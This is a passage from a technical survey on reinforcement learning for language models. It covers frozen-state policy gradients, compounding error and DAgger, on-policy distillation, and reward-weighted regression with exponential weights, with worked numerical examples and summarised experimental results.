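∇ log P(τ) = Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

This lets us treat the whole trajectory as one large action taken in the starting state. The proof for VPR then applies without change. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gradient of the success rate equals the gradient of cloning every move in the successful trajectories, evaluated at the policy that produced them. Only the distribution of starting states (prompts, for a language model) has to stay fixed, and the policy does not affect it.

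Of 100 games in the example, about 45 start with L and succeed, and 10 start with R and succeed. Cloning the successful games gives a gradient on L's score of 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.175, which is the correct gradient.

Weighting single moves also works if the weight is Q. L then has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and R has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the same values as before. The local verdict fails as a weight because it does not include what happens after the move.

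Weighting whole trajectories is noisy. If the policy wins a game despite a blunder, the blunder goes into the data, while the good moves in a lost game are left out. These errors cancel on average, because blunders are less common in wins, but that can take very many games. This is why rewarding every move helped in the toy game of Yuan and colleagues.

### Freezing the states for a small step

In practice, training often takes several steps on a batch of trajectories from an older policy, and the states in that batch are frozen whether one likes it or not. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this is safe. Let A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) be the advantage of an action under the old policy π. For a candidate policy π′, they define the policy advantage

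𝔸 = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s, a)

where d(s) is the state distribution of the old policy. Only the actions come from the new one. Suppose the updated policy follows π′ with probability α at each step and π otherwise. With discount factor γ, and with values and state frequencies scaled to be averages per step, performance changes by

α𝔸/(1 − γ) + O(α²)

Freezing the states is therefore correct to first order. Kakade and Langford also give a lower bound that holds for every α between 0 and 1. The improvement is at least

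α/(1 − γ) × ( 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) )

where ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any single state. The term that is subtracted pays for the shift in states, and it grows with α.

Suppose an update in the example raises the probability of L to 0.6, success after L to 0.95 and success after R to 0.4. The true success rate is now 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73. The frozen-state estimate is 0.745, which is the old 0.55 plus 0.07 for the better first move and 0.125 for the better second moves. It is too high because it weights the large improvement after R by 0.5, although the new policy plays R in only 40% of games. PPO's unclipped objective is a sample estimate of the same frozen-state quantity.

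This surrogate freezes the states but keeps Q, so it still favours L. VPR freezes the states and also replaces Q with a local verdict. The replacement is harmless if, in every state the policy visits,

Q(s, a) = c V(s, a) + b(s)

Here V(s, a) is the verdict, c is a positive constant, and b(s) can be any function of the state, since it acts as a baseline. One-step tasks satisfy this condition, as do tasks in which a wrong move reduces the reward by a fixed amount and does not affect the future. If c differs between states, the gradient within each state still has the right direction, but the states get the wrong relative weights. The condition fails if two valid moves lead to different futures, as L and R do.

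A verifier that looks ahead, such as a solver, can fix this. If the solver accepts only L, the gradient on L's score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is larger than the true gradient but has the right sign. However, a solver usually rates a move by how well a perfect player would do afterwards. If a perfect player would win after either L or R, the solver accepts both, even though the policy in training wins only 20% of the time after R.

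Using the policy's own state distribution also has a drawback, which was Kakade and Langford's main concern. States that the policy rarely visits contribute little to the gradient, even if the policy has to improve there to do well. They give an example with two states, i and j, where the policy initially spends 20% of its time in j. Learning to stay in i makes visits to j rarer, which slows learning in j. The share of time spent in j falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. This happens even with exact gradients and tiny steps. They proposed starting episodes from a more even spread of states.

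### Compounding error

When a learner clones an expert, its training data cover only the expert's states. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's mistakes then compound, so the guarantee for cloning worsens with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's states. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

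Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which errors do grow this fast. The learner predicts each item from the previous one, which is the correct item in training but the learner's own prediction in use. By the formula they quote, an error rate of 0.1% in training leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with about 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later predictions.

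The guarantee is better if ε measures disagreement on the *learner's* states. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is then at most uTε. The proof compares a run in which the expert takes over after t steps with one in which it takes over a step earlier. The two differ in one action, which adds cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and then at most u. Summing these differences over all T steps gives the bound.

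The bound therefore grows linearly in T if u stays small, as it does when the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. For example, a car that drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic.

### DAgger

To get a low error on its own states, the learner needs to know what the expert would do there. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects this information as follows:

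1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the result.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. These labels join all the earlier data, and the learner trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end one keeps the policy that did best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions during collection, which keeps a weak early policy from filling the data with states that a better one would never reach. If the loss is strongly convex and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T, at least one of the policies has a loss on its own states close to the loss of the best single policy on the combined data. That best policy may still be poor if no policy the learner can represent does well on all the states collected.

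Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned to steer from small images of the screen, with a human as the expert. A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover. A controller trained with an earlier method, which gradually mixes in newly trained policies, still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

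In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of standing right against one, and the cloned player got stuck there. The DAgger player got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states and the player learned to jump. The DAgger player travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

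The gain was smaller for handwriting recognition, where the learner read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. A learner that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right, one trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the input, so the states shift less than in a game.

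DAgger trains the learner to imitate the expert in the states the learner itself reaches, but it does not maximise reward. It counts every disagreement with the expert equally, whether the disagreement is harmless or sends the kart off the track. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extends the approach to use the cost of actions.

### When cloning the expert is enough

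For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for collecting labels on the learner's own states. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, that the expert is deterministic, and that training maximises log-probability. With n expert trajectories, the learner's shortfall in expected reward is then at most

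8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The length of the task does not appear. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and a long task need not require more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly.

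The old bound is still correct but indirect, because it multiplies the average error per step by T to bound the chance of any error in an episode. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they see the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Maximising the log-probability of whole trajectories makes this chance small on the expert's data, so it is equally small on the learner's.

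They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, even with labels on the learner's states. Such labels can still help if the policy has separate parameters for each time step, but neural networks normally share parameters across steps. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow as the task became longer.

This is consistent with the kart experiment, where the learner was a linear function of a tiny image and so probably could not reproduce a human's steering. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case, in which the learner cannot represent the expert but labels on its own states still help it learn to recover from mistakes.

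A noisy expert is another exception. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action at each step comes from a noise distribution with probability η, and a learner that has to do as well as the expert would without the noise. Cloning the noisy trajectories can then require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps T, roughly as (1 − η)^(−T). With 5% noise and 100 steps, only about one trajectory in 170 has no noisy step, and in the rest the expert may have gone off course.

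If the learner acts and the expert only labels, a noisy label does not change the trajectory, and the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the expert corrupted 20% of the time, and on GSM8K, with the expert sampling at a temperature of 4 to add noise. Their version of on-policy training clearly beat cloning on both tasks, and did about as well as cloning when the expert was clean.

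### On-policy distillation of language models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model, usually by cloning responses the teacher wrote. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied DAgger's idea. The student writes the response, so the states are its own, and at every token the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token given what the student has written so far. Each update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's but treats the states as fixed, because it does not differentiate through the sampling of the response.

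They distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On summarisation, the improvement over the starting student, averaged over student sizes, was 2.1 times that of earlier distillation methods. The ratio was 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic.

A common loss for this training is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution π is from the teacher's distribution q, averaged over the student's own choices. For a fixed state it is Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/q(a|s) ). The direction that reduces it fastest is

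Σ_a π(a|s) [ log q(a|s) − log π(a|s) ] ∇ log π(a|s)

Differentiating the logarithm adds a term that averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. This leaves a policy gradient in which the reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) proves this for a model that acts as its own teacher after seeing the answer. So in a fixed state, imitating the teacher this way is a policy gradient at every value of θ, though the reward changes as the student changes.

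*On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an implementation that does this by crediting each token with its own reward but not with the rewards of later tokens. The company notes that including later rewards would be more mathematically correct, but found that doing so did not improve results.

They started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had been trained to imitate 400,000 teacher responses and scored 60% on AIME'24, a competition maths benchmark. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. They estimate by extrapolation that reaching 70% through further cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation. They also cite the Qwen team's comparison, in which reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same benchmark with 17,920 GPU hours and on-policy distillation reached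 74.4% with about 1,800. Developers of large models have since adopted the method widely, and *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

### What labels on the learner's own states leave out

Ignoring later tokens has the same effect as the local verifier in the two-step example. Suppose the teacher picks L and R equally often and then makes the right second move 99% of the time. The student also picks L and R equally often, so the reward for its first token is zero on average for either choice. But the student's second move is far from the teacher's after R (a divergence of about 3.19) and close to it after L (about 0.14). Choosing L more often would reduce the divergence of the whole response, with a gradient of about 0.76 on L's score. Token-by-token training omits this gradient, so it improves the student's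 second move after R without teaching the student to avoid R.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that this can make DAgger-style training fail. In their construction, the learner chooses between two policies. The good one matches the teacher almost perfectly except in a single state, which it rarely reaches. The bad one visits that state often. If training starts with the bad policy, the data contain many visits to the state where the good policy does badly, so the bad policy looks better every time. The remedy is to give less weight to any trajectory prefix that the candidate policy would produce less often than the policy that collected the data.

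Liu and colleagues also found that the student's own trajectories are not necessarily better training data than the teacher's. If the student sees the teacher's full distribution at each step, the teacher's trajectories give the same optimal guarantee. If it sees only the probability of the action taken, learning from its own trajectories can require far more data, because it may never try the actions to which the teacher gives high probability. Sriraman and colleagues reach a different conclusion about teacher-written data because their student has to outperform a noisy teacher, whereas Liu and colleagues' student only has to match the teacher as closely as it can.

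The teacher's labels can also get worse in the states where they matter most. *Proposing Better Rollouts* reports that the teacher's probabilities become noisy on responses the teacher would rarely write, and it proposes sampling from a mixture of student and teacher. DAgger already allowed a similar mixture by letting the expert take some of the actions. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that a student can agree almost perfectly with the teacher on each token while the response as a whole is degenerate.

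A teacher that knows more than the student can also make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model as its own teacher, giving the teacher extra information such as the solution to the problem. Across five models and three competition maths benchmarks, this lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms.

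Generating new responses and labels after every update takes a lot of compute, so some developers do it only once. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes this variant, in which an early copy of the student writes all the responses, the teacher labels them, and the student trains repeatedly on the same collection. This fixes the state distribution, but after the first few updates it no longer matches the states the current student would reach.

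## Reward-weighted regression: fitting the weighted data fully

At the policy that produced the data, weighted cloning and the reward objective have the same gradient, so a single small step gives the same result under both. Training usually takes more than one step on each batch. Reward-weighted regression is the extreme case: it trains until the weighted log-probability of the batch stops improving, then collects new data. The resulting policy has a simple formula and differs from the one reached by following the reward gradient.

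### Where cloning a weighted batch ends up

Cloning reproduces the frequencies in its data, and a weight acts like a number of copies: an example with weight 2 counts as two examples. If the policy can represent any distribution, a full fit to the old policy's actions, weighted by reward, therefore gives

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) r(s, a) / Σ_b π_old(b|s) r(s, b)

In the four-action example, the old policy picks A with probability 0.1 and B with 0.3, and C and D have weight zero. The new probabilities are 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for A, 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for B, and 0 for C and D. A softmax with finite scores only approaches these values. One round of fitting raises the pass rate from 0.4 to 1. The new policy is the old one conditioned on the verifier's acceptance. A second round changes nothing, because every action the new policy samples earns a reward of 1.

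After the full fit, B is still three times as likely as A. Gradient ascent on the reward with fresh samples also solves the task, but it does not preserve this ratio between valid answers. With exact gradients and very small steps, B is about 58 times as likely as A by the time the pass rate reaches 0.99, and A's share eventually vanishes.

It keeps that variety only if the batch is large. A batch of ten samples from the old policy contains no A about 35% of the time. Fitting such a batch fully sets A's probability to zero, and no later batch can raise it again.

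### From Dayan and Hinton to robot control

The idea goes back to a procedure that Hinton proposed in 1989. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, under certain conditions, the procedure increases the average reward even when it changes the parameters a lot. An ordinary gradient method has no such guarantee, because the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between an E-step, which works out how probable each value of the hidden variable is given the observations, and an M-step, which refits the model to those probabilities. Each round of EM either raises the probability of the observations or leaves it unchanged.

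To apply EM to rewards, suppose that a lamp lights up with probability proportional to the reward of the chosen action. We see that the lamp is lit but not which action was chosen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was action a is proportional to π(a|s) r(s, a). Computing these probabilities is the E-step. The M-step fits the policy to them, which is the weighted cloning above. EM never lowers the probability that the lamp lights up, and this probability is proportional to the expected reward, so the expected reward cannot fall. With a 0/1 verifier, a lit lamp means that the verifier accepted the action.

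Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, gave the method its present name. They wanted robots to learn while operating, and considered the known algorithms too slow, too limited in scale, or too reliant on random trial policies that a physical machine cannot safely run. Peters and Schaal generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework and reduced learning from immediate rewards to a weighted regression. Other researchers later extended the method to tasks with many steps. In that form it works as follows:

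1. Run the current policy and record the states, the actions and the rewards.
2. Weight each action by the return, which is the total reward that followed it.
3. Fit a new policy to the recorded actions by weighted maximum likelihood, until the fit stops improving.
4. Discard the data and repeat with the new policy.

An action's average weight over many episodes is its long-run value Q(s, a), so a full fit multiplies π(a|s) by Q(s, a)/V(s). Actions that do better than the policy's average in that state become more probable, and those that do worse become less probable.

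### Reweight, then project

A neural network usually cannot represent the reweighted policy exactly. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, therefore split each round into two operations. The improvement operator multiplies the probability of every trajectory τ by its return R(τ) and rescales:

μ(τ) = R(τ) π_old(τ) / J(π_old)

The projection operator then finds the policy closest to μ among those the network can represent. It measures closeness by the KL divergence

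KL(μ‖π) = Σ_τ μ(τ) log( μ(τ)/π(τ) )

Since μ stays fixed during the projection, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising Σ_τ μ(τ) log π(τ), the weighted cloning objective.

If the environment is random, the projection is needed even for a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action. In the two-step task from the section on DAgger, L leads to success 90% of the time and R 20%. The reweighted distribution contains only successful games, so its success rate is 100%. If luck decides the outcome, no policy can match that, because a policy controls only the choice of action. The projection keeps the part a policy can imitate: 82% of the successful games began with L. The new policy therefore picks L with probability 0.82 and succeeds 77% of the time, up from 55%. Another round raises this to 87%, and further rounds approach the best possible value of 90%.

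REINFORCE follows from the same two operations if we cut the projection short. The gradient of the divergence is

∇KL(μ‖π) = −(1/J(π_old)) Σ_τ π_old(τ) R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)

At π = π_old, the sum equals the REINFORCE gradient. One gradient descent step on the divergence is therefore one REINFORCE step, with the step size divided by the current expected return. REINFORCE draws new samples after that one step, while reward-weighted regression minimises the divergence fully before drawing new samples.

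For μ to be a probability distribution, the returns must be nonnegative and some trajectories must have positive returns. A negative return would give a trajectory negative probability.

The two operations together leave an optimal policy unchanged. If π* has the highest expected return of any policy the network can represent, the gradient of J at π* is zero. The gradient of the divergence from the reweighted π* is a negative multiple of the gradient of J at that point, so it is also zero, and the projection stays at π*. This holds even though the reweighted π* may be a better distribution that the network cannot represent. The same argument applies to every stationary point of J, including poor ones, so it does not show that training finds the optimum.

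Ghosh and colleagues also calculate how much the reweighting gains before the projection. The expected return rises by

Var(R) / J(π_old)

where the variance is over the policy's own trajectories. In the four-action example this is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, which is the jump from 0.4 to 1. If a policy nearly always does the same thing in a predictable environment, the variance is close to zero and so is the gain. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a reason to avoid nearly deterministic policies early in training. Such a policy may perform well enough, but it has almost stopped learning.

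### A lower bound without a step limit

There remains the worry that a large change to the policy could make it worse, as it can with a policy gradient. An elementary inequality rules this out for positive returns. The curve log u lies below its tangent at u = 1, which is the line u − 1, so for every positive u

u ≥ 1 + log u

with equality only at u = 1. Let u be the ratio π(τ)/π_old(τ). The expected return of the new policy is an average over the old policy's trajectories, each weighted by this ratio, so

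J(π) = Σ_τ π_old(τ) R(τ) u(τ) ≥ J(π_old) + Σ_τ π_old(τ) R(τ) log( π(τ)/π_old(τ) )

Multiplying the inequality by R(τ) preserves its direction only if R(τ) is not negative. The right-hand side is the weighted cloning objective, apart from constants. At the old policy, the right-hand side equals J, so any increase in weighted log-probability over the old policy guarantees at least as large an increase in expected return. This holds however much the policy changes, even if the fit is incomplete.

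Kakade and Langford's frozen-state estimate, which PPO also uses, has no such guarantee. It keeps the ratio u as it is instead of taking its logarithm, but applies it to single actions in the old policy's states. This makes it linear in the new action probabilities. In a one-step task it is exactly J. In longer tasks it agrees with J only to first order. For the update in the section on DAgger, it gave 0.745 when the true success rate was 0.73. The logarithmic bound for the same update is

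0.55 + 0.45 log(0.57/0.45) + 0.10 log(0.16/0.10) ≈ 0.703

because successful games that begin with L become more frequent, from 0.45 to 0.57, and those that begin with R go from 0.10 to 0.16. The bound is further from the truth than the linear estimate, but it errs on the safe side.

The bound is safe, but it can be very loose once the policy is far from π_old, and its maximum is the reweighted policy, not the policy with the highest return. *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) addresses this by fitting the batch, constructing a new bound around the fitted policy, and fitting again, without collecting any data. This was useful for its application, bidding in online advertising auctions, where each new policy collected about a billion samples but the company could release one only every few hours or days. To imitate a fresh round of sampling, the new bound corrects the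 old samples' weights with probability ratios like PPO's, which adds noise whenever the ratios become large.

Le Roux tested the scheme with ten batches of 25 attempts each on Cartpole, a standard simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. Refitting each batch several times improved the result until the ratios became too noisy.

### Adding a constant to the reward

Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected policy gradient, but it can greatly change the result of fitting the weighted data fully. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two actions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and initially picks them equally often. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by the ratio of the rewards. The table compares these rewards with the same rewards after adding 10 and after subtracting 0.8.

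| Rewards | Odds multiplied by | Better action after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Rounds to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 11.0 and 10.8 | 1.019 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 120 |
| 0.2 and 0 | no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three versions describe the same problem, and the exact policy gradient is the same for each of them. The reason for the difference is that adding a constant c to every reward adds this term to the cloning objective:

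c Σ_a π_old(a|s) log π(a|s)

Adding a constant c to every return adds a term that clones everything the old policy did, good or bad. The term's gradient is zero at the old policy, so the first step does not change, but as soon as the policy moves, the term pulls it back. Le Roux shows that the term has exactly the effect of a penalty of c times KL(π_old‖π), and points out that a single trajectory with a large negative return could slow down learning from all the others, because making that return positive requires adding the same amount to every return.

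The formula for the gain from reweighting leads to the same conclusion. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the variance at 0.01 but raises the average from 0.9 to 10.9, so the first round gains about 0.0009 instead of 0.011.

With exact rewards, it is best to subtract as much as possible, as in the last row of the table. With noisy rewards, a full fit would then eliminate whichever action happened to look worst. Subtracting more than 0.8 would also make a weight negative, and the fit would then have no optimum. Le Roux avoids this problem by using a different bound for trajectories with negative returns, based on an exponential instead of a logarithm, so a baseline can still be subtracted. On Cartpole, subtracting nearly all of the baseline that minimises the noise gave the best results, however many times Le Roux refitted each batch.

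### When repeated rounds reach the best policy

The lower bound shows that the return never falls from one round to the next, but the rounds could still stall at a poor policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that under fairly strict conditions they do not. The conditions are:

- the fit is exact, which requires a policy that can represent any distribution in each state and the true values Q(s, a) instead of samples;
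- every reward is positive and bounded, and later rewards count for less by a constant factor per step;
- the initial policy gives every action a positive probability;
- if states or actions are continuous, they fill a closed and bounded region, and the rewards, the environment's transitions and the initial policy vary smoothly enough.

The values of all states then rise to their optimum, and the policy concentrates on the optimal actions.

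The proof relies mainly on the multiplication of odds shown in the two-action example. In any state, each round multiplies the odds of a bad action against a best one by the ratio of their Q values. These values never fall as the policy improves, and they are bounded, so they converge. Eventually the ratio for a bad action stays below some number less than 1, and the action's probability shrinks at least geometrically. Štrupl and colleagues then show that the limiting values satisfy the equation that defines the optimum. If several actions are tied for best, the theorem doesn't determine how probability is divided among them. In a one-step task, their probabilities stay in their original proportion, as those of A and B do.

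With finitely many states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, and in some cases no faster. Continuous problems can converge more slowly. Adding a constant to the rewards brings the ratios closer to 1, which causes the slowdown in the table. Štrupl and colleagues note that Dayan and Hinton had already observed this slowdown.

The exact update was tested in a small maze of four connected rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other move, so that no reward was zero. Across runs from 100 random starting policies, the average return rose smoothly to the optimum. Policy iteration, which switches every state at once to the action with the highest value under the current policy, reached the optimum in fewer rounds.

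A 0/1 verifier does not quite meet the conditions, because its rewards can be zero. This is harmless in the four-action example, where the fit simply gives C and D zero probability. But in a state where the policy never succeeds, all the weights are zero, so there is nothing to imitate. The difference between an exact fit and a neural network trained on samples matters more. For a network, Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best, and they leave the proof to future work.

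### Sharper weights can lead to a worse policy

If every round multiplies the odds by a ratio of rewards, raising the rewards to a power should reduce the number of rounds needed. In the two-action example, one round of weighting by the tenth power of the reward has the same effect as ten rounds of weighting by the reward itself. Ghosh and colleagues tried this in the four-room maze with a deliberately crude policy, which chooses among the four directions with the same set of probabilities in every square. With powers greater than 1 and a KL projection, the return rose faster at first, but training settled on a worse policy than ordinary weighting reached.

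A smaller example shows how that can happen. Suppose two states are equally frequent and the policy must use the same action probabilities in both. Action X earns a reward of 0.6 in each state, while Y earns 1.0 in one and 0.1 in the other, so X has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.55. Ordinary weighting adds up each action's rewards over the two states, giving 1.2 for X and 1.1 for Y, so repeated rounds converge to X. Squaring the rewards first gives 0.72 for X and 1.01 for Y, so training converges to Y. Raising rewards to a power favours actions whose rewards vary, and the optimal policy is no longer a fixed point.

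Random rewards, like a shared policy, can make the fit favour a worse action. In an example by Štrupl and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0, for an average of 2/3. Weighting by 3 to the power of the reward gives the safe action a weight of 3 and the risky one an average weight of (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.67. The fit therefore favours the risky action, even when each action has its own parameter. Štrupl and colleagues use this example to refute Peters and Schaal's claim that suitable increasing transformations of the reward leave the optimal solution unchanged.

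Ghosh and colleagues found two ways to keep learning fast without losing the optimal policy. The first uses a different divergence for the projection, an α-divergence chosen to match the power. They prove that this makes the optimal policy a fixed point again. The second starts training with a high power and gradually lowers it to 1. In the maze, both versions learned quickly and reached the optimal policy.

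### Exponential weights

The most common transformation is the exponential. It is always positive, so it accepts negative rewards, and it removes the dependence on added constants: adding 10 to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, weight each action by

exp( A(s, a)/β )

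where A is the advantage and β is a positive constant, the temperature. A lower temperature makes the weights sharper.

They derive this from a constrained problem: maximise the frozen-state estimate of the return, but keep the average KL divergence from the data-collecting policy μ below a limit. In each state, this amounts to maximising

Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a) − β Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) )

and the solution is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β). Fitting a network to this solution gives cloning with exponential weights, if one leaves out a normalising factor that differs between states. So a full fit with these weights approximately maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving the data.

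With a 0/1 verifier, exponential weighting reduces the weight of invalid actions relative to valid ones instead of filtering them out. In the four-action example with β = 1, valid actions count e ≈ 2.72 times as much as invalid ones. The new policy is about (0.16, 0.48, 0.24, 0.12), with a pass rate of 0.64. B is again three times as likely as A, but the invalid actions C and D keep some probability. As β approaches zero, the new policy approaches the one produced by the 0/1 filter.

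Peng and colleagues' algorithm keeps the 50,000 most recent samples, adds about 2,000 in each round, fits a value function to estimate the baseline, and then takes 1,000 gradient steps on the policy, which is far more than one step but not a complete fit. It also caps the weights so that a few very large ones can't dominate the update. On the simulated robot task HalfCheetah, it reached an average return of 9,136, compared with 1,400 for reward-weighted regression and 4,920 for PPO. On Walker2d, the figures were 5,813, 406 and 2,617. The strongest competitor, soft actor-critic, did about equally well on these two tasks and much better on a simulated humanoid, with 8,048 against 4,996.

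Their version of reward-weighted regression also used exponential weights, so the exponential alone does not explain the improvement. When Peng and colleagues removed parts of their algorithm one at a time, the baseline and the reuse of old samples mattered most. The baseline is constant within each state and cancels there, but it still affects the fit because all states share one network. Without a baseline, the weight depends on how good the state is as well as on the action, so the fit probably concentrates on states where everything goes well and neglects those where the choice of action matters.

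The method can also learn from a fixed data set, without collecting new samples. It is then behavioural cloning with larger weights for better actions. Peng and colleagues report that when it learned from recordings of trained policies, it matched or exceeded their performance.

Exponential weights have the same problems as other sharper weights. Štrupl and colleagues' transformation, 3 to the power of the reward, is an exponential. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the reweighted distribution always has at least as high a return as the old policy, but they know of no projection guaranteed to keep the optimal policy fixed. Luck matters less if the exponent contains an estimate of the average return instead of a single outcome. Peng and colleagues' value function does part of this averaging.

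### A use on conversations

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to conversations. Each conversation's reward weights the log-probability of everything the model wrote in it. The logarithmic bound justifies training on conversations that an earlier policy produced. Training makes a single pass over the data, so it lies between one policy gradient step and a full fit.

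The basic version is called ReFit. A variant, SWiFt, standardises the rewards within each task, as GRPO does. This makes some weights negative, so the lower bound no longer holds. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, attempted each task three times at different temperatures. The reward was GPT-4o's rating of each conversation out of 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Although the stated goal is to learn to ask clarifying questions, the simulated user follows a script in which it asks for a solution, encourages the model to think more deeply, and asks for a final answer. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the model answers better over three turns.

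The natural comparison is with filtered cloning. Mukherjee and colleagues' filtered-cloning baseline, STaR-GATE, fine-tunes only on the best-rated conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the model had to write out its reasoning.

| Benchmark | Untrained | STaR-GATE | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7 | 69.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 27.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
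| OpenBookQA | 36.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| SciQA | 49.6 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| CoSQL | 20.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| MathDial | 0.0 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Weighting did clearly better than filtering on ARC, MMLU and SciQA. Much of this advantage disappeared when the model did not have to write out its reasoning. On ARC, for example, STaR-GATE then scored 79.7%, ReFit 77.3% and SWiFt 77.8%, with standard errors of about 3 points. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 experiments.

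Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to using the whole reward instead of a threshold. That explanation applies only to graded rewards, because weighting by a 0/1 reward is the same as filtering. Graded rewards also bring back the problem of added constants. The untrained model's conversations on ARC were rated about 6.5 out of 10 on average, so ReFit gives substantial weight even to mediocre ones, and part of its training just clones the model's own output. Standardising the rewards removes this cloning.

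The accuracy gains are also much larger than the gains in the reward that training was meant to increase. On ARC, accuracy doubled under ReFit while the average rating rose only from 6.5 to 7.1, so some of the improvement may come from giving the final answer in the expected form. On MMLU, OpenBookQA and CoSQL, the rating fell below that of the untrained model, dropping from 5.7 to 4.9 on CoSQL. The lower bound does not rule this out. It guarantees an improvement in the average over all conversations the old policy could produce, but training on three samples per task can raise the weighted log-probability of those samples without raising that average.

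## MaxRL: averaging over correct answers or over all answers

On fresh samples, the gradient of filtered cloning is a multiple of the policy gradient. The multiple can differ between prompts, and it then determines which prompts the model learns from most.

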